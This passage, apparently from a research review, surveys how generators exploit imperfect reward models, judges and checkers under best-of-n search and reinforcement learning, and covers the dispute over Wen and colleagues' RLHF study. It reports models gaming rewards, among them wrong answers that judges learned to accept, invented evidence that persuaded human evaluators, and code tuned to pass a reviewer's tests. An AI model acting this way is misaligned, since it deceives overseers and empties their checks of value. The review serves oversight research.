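Their own larger replication, with ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and 120 tasks, weakens the result further. They had predicted in writing beforehand that the weak checker's choices would get worse again. Instead, the true score levelled off. It was 0.191 at *n* = 256 and 0.184 at *n* = 4,096, a difference that could be chance. A stronger learned checker kept finding better programs up to *n* = 4,096, where its choices scored 0.357.

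What did carry over was a loss relative to the perfect checker. At *n* = 4,096 the weak checker's choices had on average 32% of the true score that selection by execution reached, and the strong checker's had 59%. At *n* = 2 both had been at about 94%. So a learned checker wastes more and more of a longer search, even where it never makes the results worse. (The pair report a similar but milder loss for language models that judged real code without running it.)

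They had hoped to predict the size of this loss from a single number, the correlation ρ between true quality and the checker's score. If the two are jointly normal, the expected gain from best-of-*n* is exactly ρ times what a perfect checker would give. A checker with ρ = 0.5 gets half the gain, and it needs a far larger *n* to make up the difference. But the weak checker in the replication had a correlation of about 0.5 and got only 32%. The formula also rules out any decline, so it can't explain the fall in the small experiment. A developer who knows only how well a checker's scores correlate with quality overall can't tell whether a longer search will help.

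### When more search starts to hurt

Correlation fails as a guide because it describes all of the outputs, while best-of-*n* uses only those at the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise with the same *u* as before, the share of outputs that score lower than a given one. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of outputs at that rank. Since selection makes an output at rank *u* *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, the average quality of the winner is

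$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

When a reward model picks the highest-scoring of *n* = 64 outputs, half of the chosen outputs come from about the top 1% of scores. The model could rank the other 99% perfectly and still choose badly.

More search can lower quality only if *Q* turns downwards somewhere, so that a higher-ranked output is worse on average than a slightly lower-ranked one. Where *Q* turns downwards determines how large *n* must be before anyone notices. If the reward model is wrong only about the top 0.1% of outputs, the error can change the share of correct winners by at most 1 percentage point at *n* = 10, but by up to 63 points at *n* = 1,000. A developer who tested only small values of *n* would see quality rise with *n*.

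Whether *Q* turns down depends on how likely the reward model is to make very large errors. Suppose that true quality has a maximum and that the errors are independent of it:

- With normally distributed errors, a huge error is so improbable that an extreme score almost requires high quality as well. More search keeps helping.
- With errors whose probability falls off exponentially (a Laplace distribution), quality levels off below the maximum.
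- With heavier tails than that, a single enormous error is the likeliest explanation of an extreme score. The score then says almost nothing about quality, and as *n* grows the winners end up no better than random outputs.

The results can be even worse if the reward model's scores are more erratic for bad outputs than for good ones. Most of the extreme scores then belong to bad outputs, and even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random pick. In simulations, *n* was sometimes too small to show the decline. With one mildly heavy-tailed distribution, quality was still rising at *n* = 512, although in theory it must eventually come back down.

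Gui and colleagues then looked for downturns in real reward models. They used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt on five tasks, each answer marked correct or incorrect. For 13 reward models they computed a *tail excess*, which is how much more often the model's top-scored eighth of answers is correct than answers to the prompt in general. A negative value means that the top-scored answers are correct less often than average. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at *n* = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by *n* = 32. With three other reward models, any selection lowered correctness on the programming problems, and correctness at *n* = 32 was 8 to 17 points lower than for a random answer.

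The paper makes only a modest claim about predicting when a limit on *n* will help. For each combination, the team divided the prompts into two halves and measured the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they used the same data to choose a limit on *n*, then checked on the other half whether the limit helped. A low tail excess predicted this very well. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess would correctly identify which was which about 98% of the time. But the figure for the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was 97%, and the data can't show which is the better predictor. There were also only nine cases to predict. In the six bad combinations, limiting *n* raised correctness by about 9 points on average. A softer selection rule, which doesn't always take the top answer, did about as well.

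Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail excess indicates which values of *n* are at risk, but calculating it requires knowing which answers are correct. The spread of the scores can be measured without those labels, but on its own it was a poor predictor. A test on 32 answers per prompt also gives no assurance about *n* = 100. An overseer therefore needs to know how large a search the developer ran and whether anybody tested the reward model on a search of that size.

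### Several reward models instead of one

Limiting *n* gives up some of the search. The alternative is to make the reward model harder to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tries to do this by training five proxies instead of one. It copies the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and most of the experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were flipped to match roughly how often human raters disagree.

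They combined the five scores for an answer in three ways. The first is the mean. The second is the lowest of the five, so that an answer needs the approval of every proxy. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement,

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance},$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

With the lowest score or the penalty, best-of-*n* showed no overoptimization up to *n* = 12,500, with or without the flipped labels. The final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were flipped. The mean also worked with clean labels but led to overoptimization with flipped ones. If one proxy greatly overrates an answer, it raises the mean, while the other two methods discount the answer because the other proxies disagree. Four proxies did nearly as well as five, but three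 did noticeably worse.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The same two methods reduced it, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original generator. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

The repair works only for errors on which the proxies differ. Coste and colleagues trained all five on the same data from the same starting model, varying only the random initialization of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. This was enough to make the proxies differ in the experiment, where many of the errors came from noise. It would not help with a fault that all five would learn from the data, such as a general preference for long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper, which Gui and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate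 but do not eliminate reward hacking".

In the earlier example with the hard mathematics problem, 83% of the answers that passed were wrong. Adding a second checker that also accepts 5% of wrong answers, and keeping only the answers that both accept, lowers that share only if the two checkers make different mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of wrong answers get past both, and the share of wrong answers among those that pass falls to 20%. If both miss the same 5%, the share stays at 83%.

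## Training a model against a judge that accepts some wrong answers

Unlike best-of-*n*, training can turn an error that occasionally gets past the judge into one the generator makes often. Zhou measured this in a July 2026 preprint and reported enough data to calculate what the judge's acceptance was worth before and after training.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each with a single whole-number answer. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then scored its own answers from 0 to 1 without an answer key, accepting those that scored 0.5 or more. When it accepted some answers to a question and rejected others, Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one for DPO. Most experiments ran for two rounds, with three seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random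 numbers).

The held-out check compared the model's final answers with the dataset's answers on test questions not used in training, and its result was never shown to the judge.

Zhou also kept the model's accuracy low to leave many wrong answers for training to work on. The model had to return only a final answer and a short trace, with Qwen3's "thinking" mode switched off. Under these conditions, the main 4-billion-parameter model got about 20% of the questions right, while models that could reason at length got 76% to 88%.

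On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

Because the generator and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou tested this by having a frozen copy of the original judge grade the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, the frozen judge's miss rate rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. So the wrong answers had become harder to catch. Those the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

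A control run used the exact-match check as the reward and kept everything else the same. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, which is good evidence that rewarding the judge's verdict caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points, so even a perfect reward improved the model little in so short a run. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward is therefore weaker evidence against that reward than it seems.

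### What an acceptance was worth

Zhou also had other judges grade the same answers without any retraining. The likelihood ratios and the last column below follow from the miss rates and acceptance rates reported for the seed in which training had the mildest effect.

| Judge | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Correct among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% → 91% | 1.48 → 1.07 | 28% → 21% |
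| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 1.62 → 1.12 | 30% → 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 1.66 → 1.22 | 31% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 1.56 → 1.14 | 29% → 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 1.27 → 1.06 | 25% → 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 1.71 → 1.16 | 31% → 23% |

Before training, an answer had a 21% chance of being right, or 28% if the self-judge accepted it. After training, those chances were 20% and 21%. The judge's acceptance was weak evidence to begin with, and self-play removed most of its value.

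Acceptance by the other judges also became weaker evidence that an answer was correct, even though they had no part in the training. Llama's miss rate rose the least, but Llama also accepted fewer correct answers (65%, down from 75%), so its likelihood ratio fell about as much as the others'. Training against one judge had produced errors that other judges were also more likely to miss.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

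In the earlier experiments with reward models, taking the lowest score from a panel prevented overoptimization by best-of-*n*. Zhou's panel of three judges from different model families did much worse. After self-play, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama did alone.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that two judges each accept 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of plausible ones, and that half of the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge then misses 55% of wrong answers. Both judges miss 42.5%, compared with about 30% if their mistakes were independent, because the plausible answers tend to fool both. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the share that both miss rises to 81%. Zhou proves that the same problem affects majority votes and every other rule under which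 an extra acceptance can never turn approval into rejection.

The proof assumes that one shared signal drives all the verdicts, and the data only partly support that assumption. All three judges accepted the same 581 of roughly 1,050 wrong answers. If they had made mistakes independently at the same miss rates, all three would have accepted about 497. So most of the panel's failure came from its members' high miss rates after training, and the overlap between their mistakes added less.

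Using the panel as the training reward raised its miss rate from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, went from missing 56% of the wrong answers to missing 85%. Passing three judges at once seems to have required errors that were more convincing to judges in general.

Choosing more accurate judges may not produce a better panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The leading commercial models were more accurate than the open-weight ones but shared more of their remaining errors, even when they came from different companies. Six of them provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight judges raised this to 3.8.

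### How much room the errors have

The gap between acceptance and accuracy equals the wrong answers that the judge accepts minus the correct ones that it rejects. With accuracy *a*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*,

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)m - af \le 1-a.$$

At any one moment this bound is true by definition, because *m* cannot exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment could contradict only the version that uses the accuracy before training, and only if accuracy fell during training. The experiments are still informative because they show how close training came to the bound. In the main experiment, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. When the 4B model could reason at length, it started with 84% of its answers correct, and the gap after training was 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model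 started at 89%, and the judge ended up accepting slightly fewer answers than were correct.

A judge can have a small gap and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the run with full reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers even after training, so its acceptance had a likelihood ratio below 2. If accuracy stayed at its initial 84%, the judge's acceptance raised the probability that an answer was right only to about 90%.

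### Repetitions with other models and methods

Zhou found a similar gap in code without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and the same model judged them. With one program per problem, the acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Even if the judge had accepted every correct program, only about a third of the accepted winners would be correct, compared with 57% of the accepted single programs. Part of this is the base-rate effect of long searches on hard problems.

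In self-play with Gemma-3-12B, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds while accuracy stayed flat, and the miss rate climbed from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Neither acceptance nor the miss rate rose in the other two seeds. All five used the same recipe, so chance partly determined whether the generator learned to exploit the judge's errors. The three runs with higher acceptance also produced longer answers, with 40% to 44% hitting the length limit, up from 14%. With Qwen, the wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter. Length is therefore a poor warning sign in general, though it separated the two groups of Gemma runs well.

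All of these results come from one author, who used models with at most 14 billion parameters and mostly problems whose answers a program can check. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran an independent test without the most artificial condition. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they wrote ordinary worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Wang trained them against judges with fixed weights, using GRPO (*group relative policy optimization*), which favours responses that score above their group's average.

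Across 12 combinations of judge and generator, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy fell sharply under the weaker judges. With a small OLMo judge, the 0.5B generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept essentially everything. In a typical error, a much better judge accepted a solution that correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but adds them up to 31 instead of 41.

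In Wang's control, which used the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose by about 5 points for the 1.5B model but showed no detectable gain for the 0.5B model, so the smaller model's flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judge. Accuracy tracked during training can also mislead. The accuracy of randomly sampled training answers rose, in one case from 23% to 47%, but in the combinations that Wang examined, this was mostly because the model gave its single most likely answer more consistently, and that answer was right about as often as before.

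The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was still somewhat informative late in training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B initially accepted 16% of the 0.5B generator's wrong answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Late in training it accepted 47%, so the ratio was at most 2.1. For Qwen2.5-1.5B judging the same generator, the ratio fell from 1.8 to at most 1.01. Within a model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely, so size alone is a poor predictor.

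### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, and could accept only if the two matched. The judge could see the generator's answer throughout.

If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its miss rate therefore cannot exceed the rate at which it gets such problems wrong when it works alone. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems alone, so the limit was 7%. Its actual miss rate was 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its supposedly independent solution. An overseer can run the same comparison on any judge described as checking answers by solving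 the problems itself.

Hiding the generator's answer entirely worked equally well. The judge then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after self-play. The likelihood ratio was about 80, and roughly 95% of the answers the judge accepted were right, although only a fifth of all answers were. When Zhou used this judge's verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. The generator's accuracy at arithmetic still did not improve, even though the reward was no longer misleading.

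The comparison favours the remedy in one respect, because the judge was allowed to reason and the generator was not. Reasoning enabled the judge to solve 93% of the problems. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens (word fragments) for its verdict and the judge that solved the problem had 2,048, so some of the improvement in those runs may come from the extra computation.

The remedy also fails in some conditions:

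- The judge must be able to solve the task. On the programming problems, sketching its own solution first made the 1.7B judge slightly worse (the gap went from 0.588 to 0.637), since most of its own solutions were wrong. For the 8B judge the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227, and a 14B judge did no better than that.
- The answers must be easy to compare. Two whole numbers either match or don't, but two essays or two research plans can differ and both be good.
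- The judge and the generator must not make the same mistakes. The only wrong answer that the solving judge accepted in the smaller Gemma audit came from an ambiguous question.

### Which errors training picks up

Nobody designed the errors that Zhou's and Wang's judges made, so it is hard to tell which errors the generator learned to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* added known errors to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Two small models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect checker.

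Random errors mostly slowed the models' learning, even at rates of 20% and 50%, and so did systematic false alarms. For example, one checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repeated words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

Misses that followed a pattern did lasting harm. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close, the models improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50, the checker's miss rate was close to 1. Almost every answer earned the reward, which left nothing to learn from, because the method compares answers to the same question with one another. When the checker accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", the models began otherwise sound working with that word and again stalled below their potential. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation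 computer code and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

The paper explains the difference by asking how good the answers that contain a trigger already are. Let *r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of *r* among the answers to the same question. The *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t* is the average

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

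over the set *S*ₜ of answers that contain it. If a trigger is common at the start and its answers are worse than average, rewarding it tends to cause a collapse. If they are better than average, the usual result is a stall. Rare triggers with bad answers die out on their own, because training rewards correct answers more often. But rare triggers with good answers can spread along with the correct reasoning.

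For this reason, a low miss rate at the start doesn't guarantee that training will go well. In one test, the team changed the checker to accept close answers on only one side of the true value, which halved the range it accepted. This checker made fewer errors at first but did more damage, probably because it pushed the models consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

Replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing a collapse required doing so every second step. In most of these rescued runs, the faulty checker's miss rate still rose to 1 because the models learned to combine the trigger with correct work. The models were now good at the task, but the faulty checker's acceptance no longer gave any information about whether an individual answer was correct.

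These triggers are features of the answer, so a generator can produce them for any question. Other errors occur only on one question or one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied these narrower errors in 814 training runs. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know", and 0 for a rejected answer.

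Generators learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, but mostly only on the questions they were trained on. The clearest evidence comes from an artificial judge that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers, which left no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the generator's wrong answers to the training questions and 35% to 36% of those to new questions, because the generator had memorized which wrong answers the judge accepted. An overseer who measured this judge's miss rate on new questions would get about 35%, and would trust its acceptance of the training answers far too much.

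In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the judge's miss rate rose on questions that the model had never trained on. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer does carry over to new questions. For example, a model trained against a judge that rewarded long answers gave long answers everywhere. An answer to a word problem that shows its working has a form that can look convincing, while a bare name or date has very little form. This difference would reconcile the two results, though neither paper tested it.

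Wrong rejections did affect answers to new questions when they were concentrated on one kind of question. A strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former-state capitals that it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time, so it had not forgotten them. Training against a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges wrongly rejected the same kind of answer.

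If the generator has a safe way to avoid answering, patterned false alarms can delay training and also remove a whole category of correct answers from the record. The likelihood ratio does not capture this harm, because the remaining answers may be as reliable as ever.

### More acceptance and a larger share of errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training against a fixed checker reduces correctness. RLVR is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. If it accepts a share *p* of all answers, and a share *q* of those accepted answers are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*).

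Training pushes *p* up and takes no account of *q*. If *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%, the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%. In general, correctness is falling whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift towards wrong answers among the accepted ones costs more than the extra acceptances bring in.

Whether *q* grows depends on how the three groups of answers are connected inside the model. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers likelier. In an idealized version of training with very small steps, *q* grows exactly when

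$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted answers even more. Learning to lay out a solution neatly might have this effect, if neatness helps wrong answers more than right ones. A negative first term can limit the errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the directions stay the same. So once wrong answers make up a large part of what the checker accepts, training tends to produce more of them.

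Moya and colleagues also prove that even a complete log of the prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters cannot show whether the checker accepted wrong answers. If the checker gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in one where some are wrong, training goes the same way in both and the logs are identical. A program that looks for wrongly accepted answers using only the log would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. The result does not cover a person who reads the answers and can tell that some are wrong, because that person adds knowledge that the log does not contain.

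They built an extreme case to illustrate the theory. A small Qwen model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so a model that copied the hint would pass. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the checker accepted. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the test answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

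Checking a sample of the accepted answers reversed this. Each time an audit found a wrong accepted answer, the method made that answer less likely and adjusted the update so that it didn't change the overall acceptance rate. The probability taken from wrong accepted answers therefore had to go to correct ones. In the final test, 97.2% of answers were correct with all accepted answers audited, and 95.2% with a quarter audited. The errors here were all of one easily recognized kind, so auditing a quarter may not be enough when errors are more varied.

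### A fallible critic that kept helping

Training on an imperfect critic does not always end this way. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its results. Testing a proposal directly requires training and evaluating a model, which is expensive. The critics learned from about 27,000 proposals with known outcomes, and the larger one's predictions were correct 68.5% of the time.

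In one set of runs, the team kept this critic's weights fixed and used it as the only reward source. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters proposed changes, the critic judged each one several times, and the majority verdict set the reward. The team did not run real tests of the proposals during training. The real performance of the model's proposals generally improved over up to 160 training steps.

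The critic differed from Zhou's judge in two ways that may have helped. It was trained on the results of experiments, which may have taught it to favour ideas that work over ideas that sound good. It also never read the generator's own pitch, because another model first rewrote each proposal as a neutral summary, so the generator could not get a better verdict just by adding persuasive claims. Bai and colleagues did not test how much either feature contributed.

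The evidence is also thin. The team reports the longer runs on only two selected tasks, clustering and graph generation, and the critic's training data included proposals for both. In the main experiments, the team ran a real test whenever four or more of the critic's 16 votes disagreed with the majority, which happened for about 36% of proposals, and relied on the critic for the rest. With the same number of real tests, this allowed nearly three times as many training steps as testing every proposal, and the resulting models scored higher on average (25.2 against 19.6 for the smaller model). On the team's benchmark, a similar rule caught about 70% of the critic's errors. The critic's votes largely agreed on the remaining errors, so those would have gone straight into the reward.

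Bai and colleagues do not report the critic's miss rate on proposals the model made after training. The critic-only runs therefore show that the critic's verdicts could still improve the generator after many steps, but not how much its approval of any one late proposal is worth.

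## Human evaluators after RLHF: a disputed finding

Model judges missed more wrong answers once a generator had trained against them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that this also happens to people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They reported that people approved a model's answers more often after RLHF and missed many more of the wrong ones, although the answers were no more accurate. In late 2025, three researchers who had set out to build on this work reported serious bugs in its code.

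### How the experiment worked

The team used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

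The generators had 7 billion parameters, and the team trained them with three different rewards:

- **QuALITY, task-specific reward.** A reward model learned to imitate people's earlier verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- **QuALITY, general reward.** A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- **APPS.** The reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the team wanted a reward that resembled their checking.

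People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. They could see the whole passage, but few could have read it in that time, since passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. For APPS, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators counted as approving an output if they were more than 50% confident that it was correct.

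### What the evaluators missed

The last column below gives 1/*m*, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio of approval.

| Task and reward | Miss rate | Rise | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 points | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| QuALITY, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 points | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 points | 3.4 → 2.1 |

The abstract, including the version in the ICLR 2025 proceedings, gives the rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators missed rose by about 60% in both cases.

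The team calculated miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each reward. The rise therefore can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

Approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 on APPS, while the answers' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the share of mistaken verdicts rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Approving more wrong answers can't by itself explain a 15.6-point rise in mistakes alongside a 6-point rise in approval. The share of correct answers that evaluators rejected must also have risen, by roughly 10 percentage points if about half of the answers were correct.

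Carelessness probably doesn't explain the errors, because Wen and colleagues found that evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model's training. The APPS result is statistically weaker, since it comes from ten people and barely reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049).

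The outputs had also changed. On QuALITY, the model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. One answer about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

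The incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests than on following the logic. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from before training passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out, and the evaluator caught the error.

As a control, the team trained models on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the miss rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

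### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward. They reproduced the original training pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The original team's released starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. These results made them suspicious, so they checked the code and found two major problems.

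The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, so the generator received only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not.

For both QuALITY rewards, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the generator's argument, but not the passage, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the passages, so at best it could learn which arguments tended to sound right.

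With both problems present, the generator usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, but training could still make the arguments more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues argue that a developer would treat either problem as a major bug, and that both would exaggerate the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The original paper criticized earlier studies for inducing misleading behaviour on purpose and presented its own pipeline as standard, but if the critics are right, its QuALITY experiments belong with those studies.

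The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit may have favoured dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with these problems corrected, but they would be somewhat surprised if the problems explained most of its effect.

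### What happened after the corrections

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three setups, QuALITY with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the generator and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer inputs. They also had the generator reason before answering, and prompted the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and not to trust unverified quotations.

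Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. With enough information, the same general kind of training improved the model's answers.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, the critics removed the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the model failed to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with both bugs back in place. This contradicts the critique's summary, which attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to those two bugs. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the critics did not test which. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile, which seems fair.

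A larger limitation of the corrected experiment is that no people judged its outputs. Chandna and colleagues reason that a generator has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people, and they count it as doing so only if accuracy falls while reward rises. But the miss rate can rise even when accuracy rises too.

Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, and the miss rate rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original. If evaluators never rejected a correct answer, the share of approved answers that were correct would rise from 67% to 79%. An overseer would be better off, but approved answers would be only 7 points more likely to be correct than unchecked ones, down from 18. Nobody knows whether this happened in the corrected run.

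### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues contacted the original team in late 2024 and again in June 2025. They posted the critique on the discussion forum LessWrong in December 2025, with a reply from the original team. The later version for ICLR 2026 omits that reply.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it, so they still considered the effect on human evaluators unintended. They called the experiment a "model organism", meaning a model built to study a particular failure. They said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

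This is partly reasonable, because a real rater often can't check everything, and a reward model trained on such ratings will inherit the weakness. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage, so they could look up a quotation, while the reward model could not. The first author also pointed to earlier work in which human judges did not see the full text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

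The "model organism" description is also hard to reconcile with the paper's stated focus on behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A reader of the critique raised the same objection and noted that later papers had cited the result as a natural example of misalignment. The disagreement remains unresolved. The original team accepts that the line between intended and unintended is debatable, but stands by its claim.

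### Which claims survive

The dispute doesn't affect the general claim that training a model for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say this is clearly true in theory and has happened in deployed products, though the developers of those products were optimizing for feedback from users, not the ratings from hired annotators used in standard RLHF.

Whether this experiment demonstrates the effect depends on the task. Nobody has challenged the human measurements, and people probably did miss more errors from these trained models. On QuALITY, however, the experiment no longer supports the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline causes this. It shows what can happen when neither the generator nor the reward model has the information needed to get the answer right.

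The programming result holds up better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The reward came from two fixed, easy tests that the team chose to resemble the evaluators' own checks. The result suggests that training a model to pass a reviewer's usual checks can produce programs with more errors that the reviewer misses. It does not show that a reward model trained on human ratings would have the same effect.

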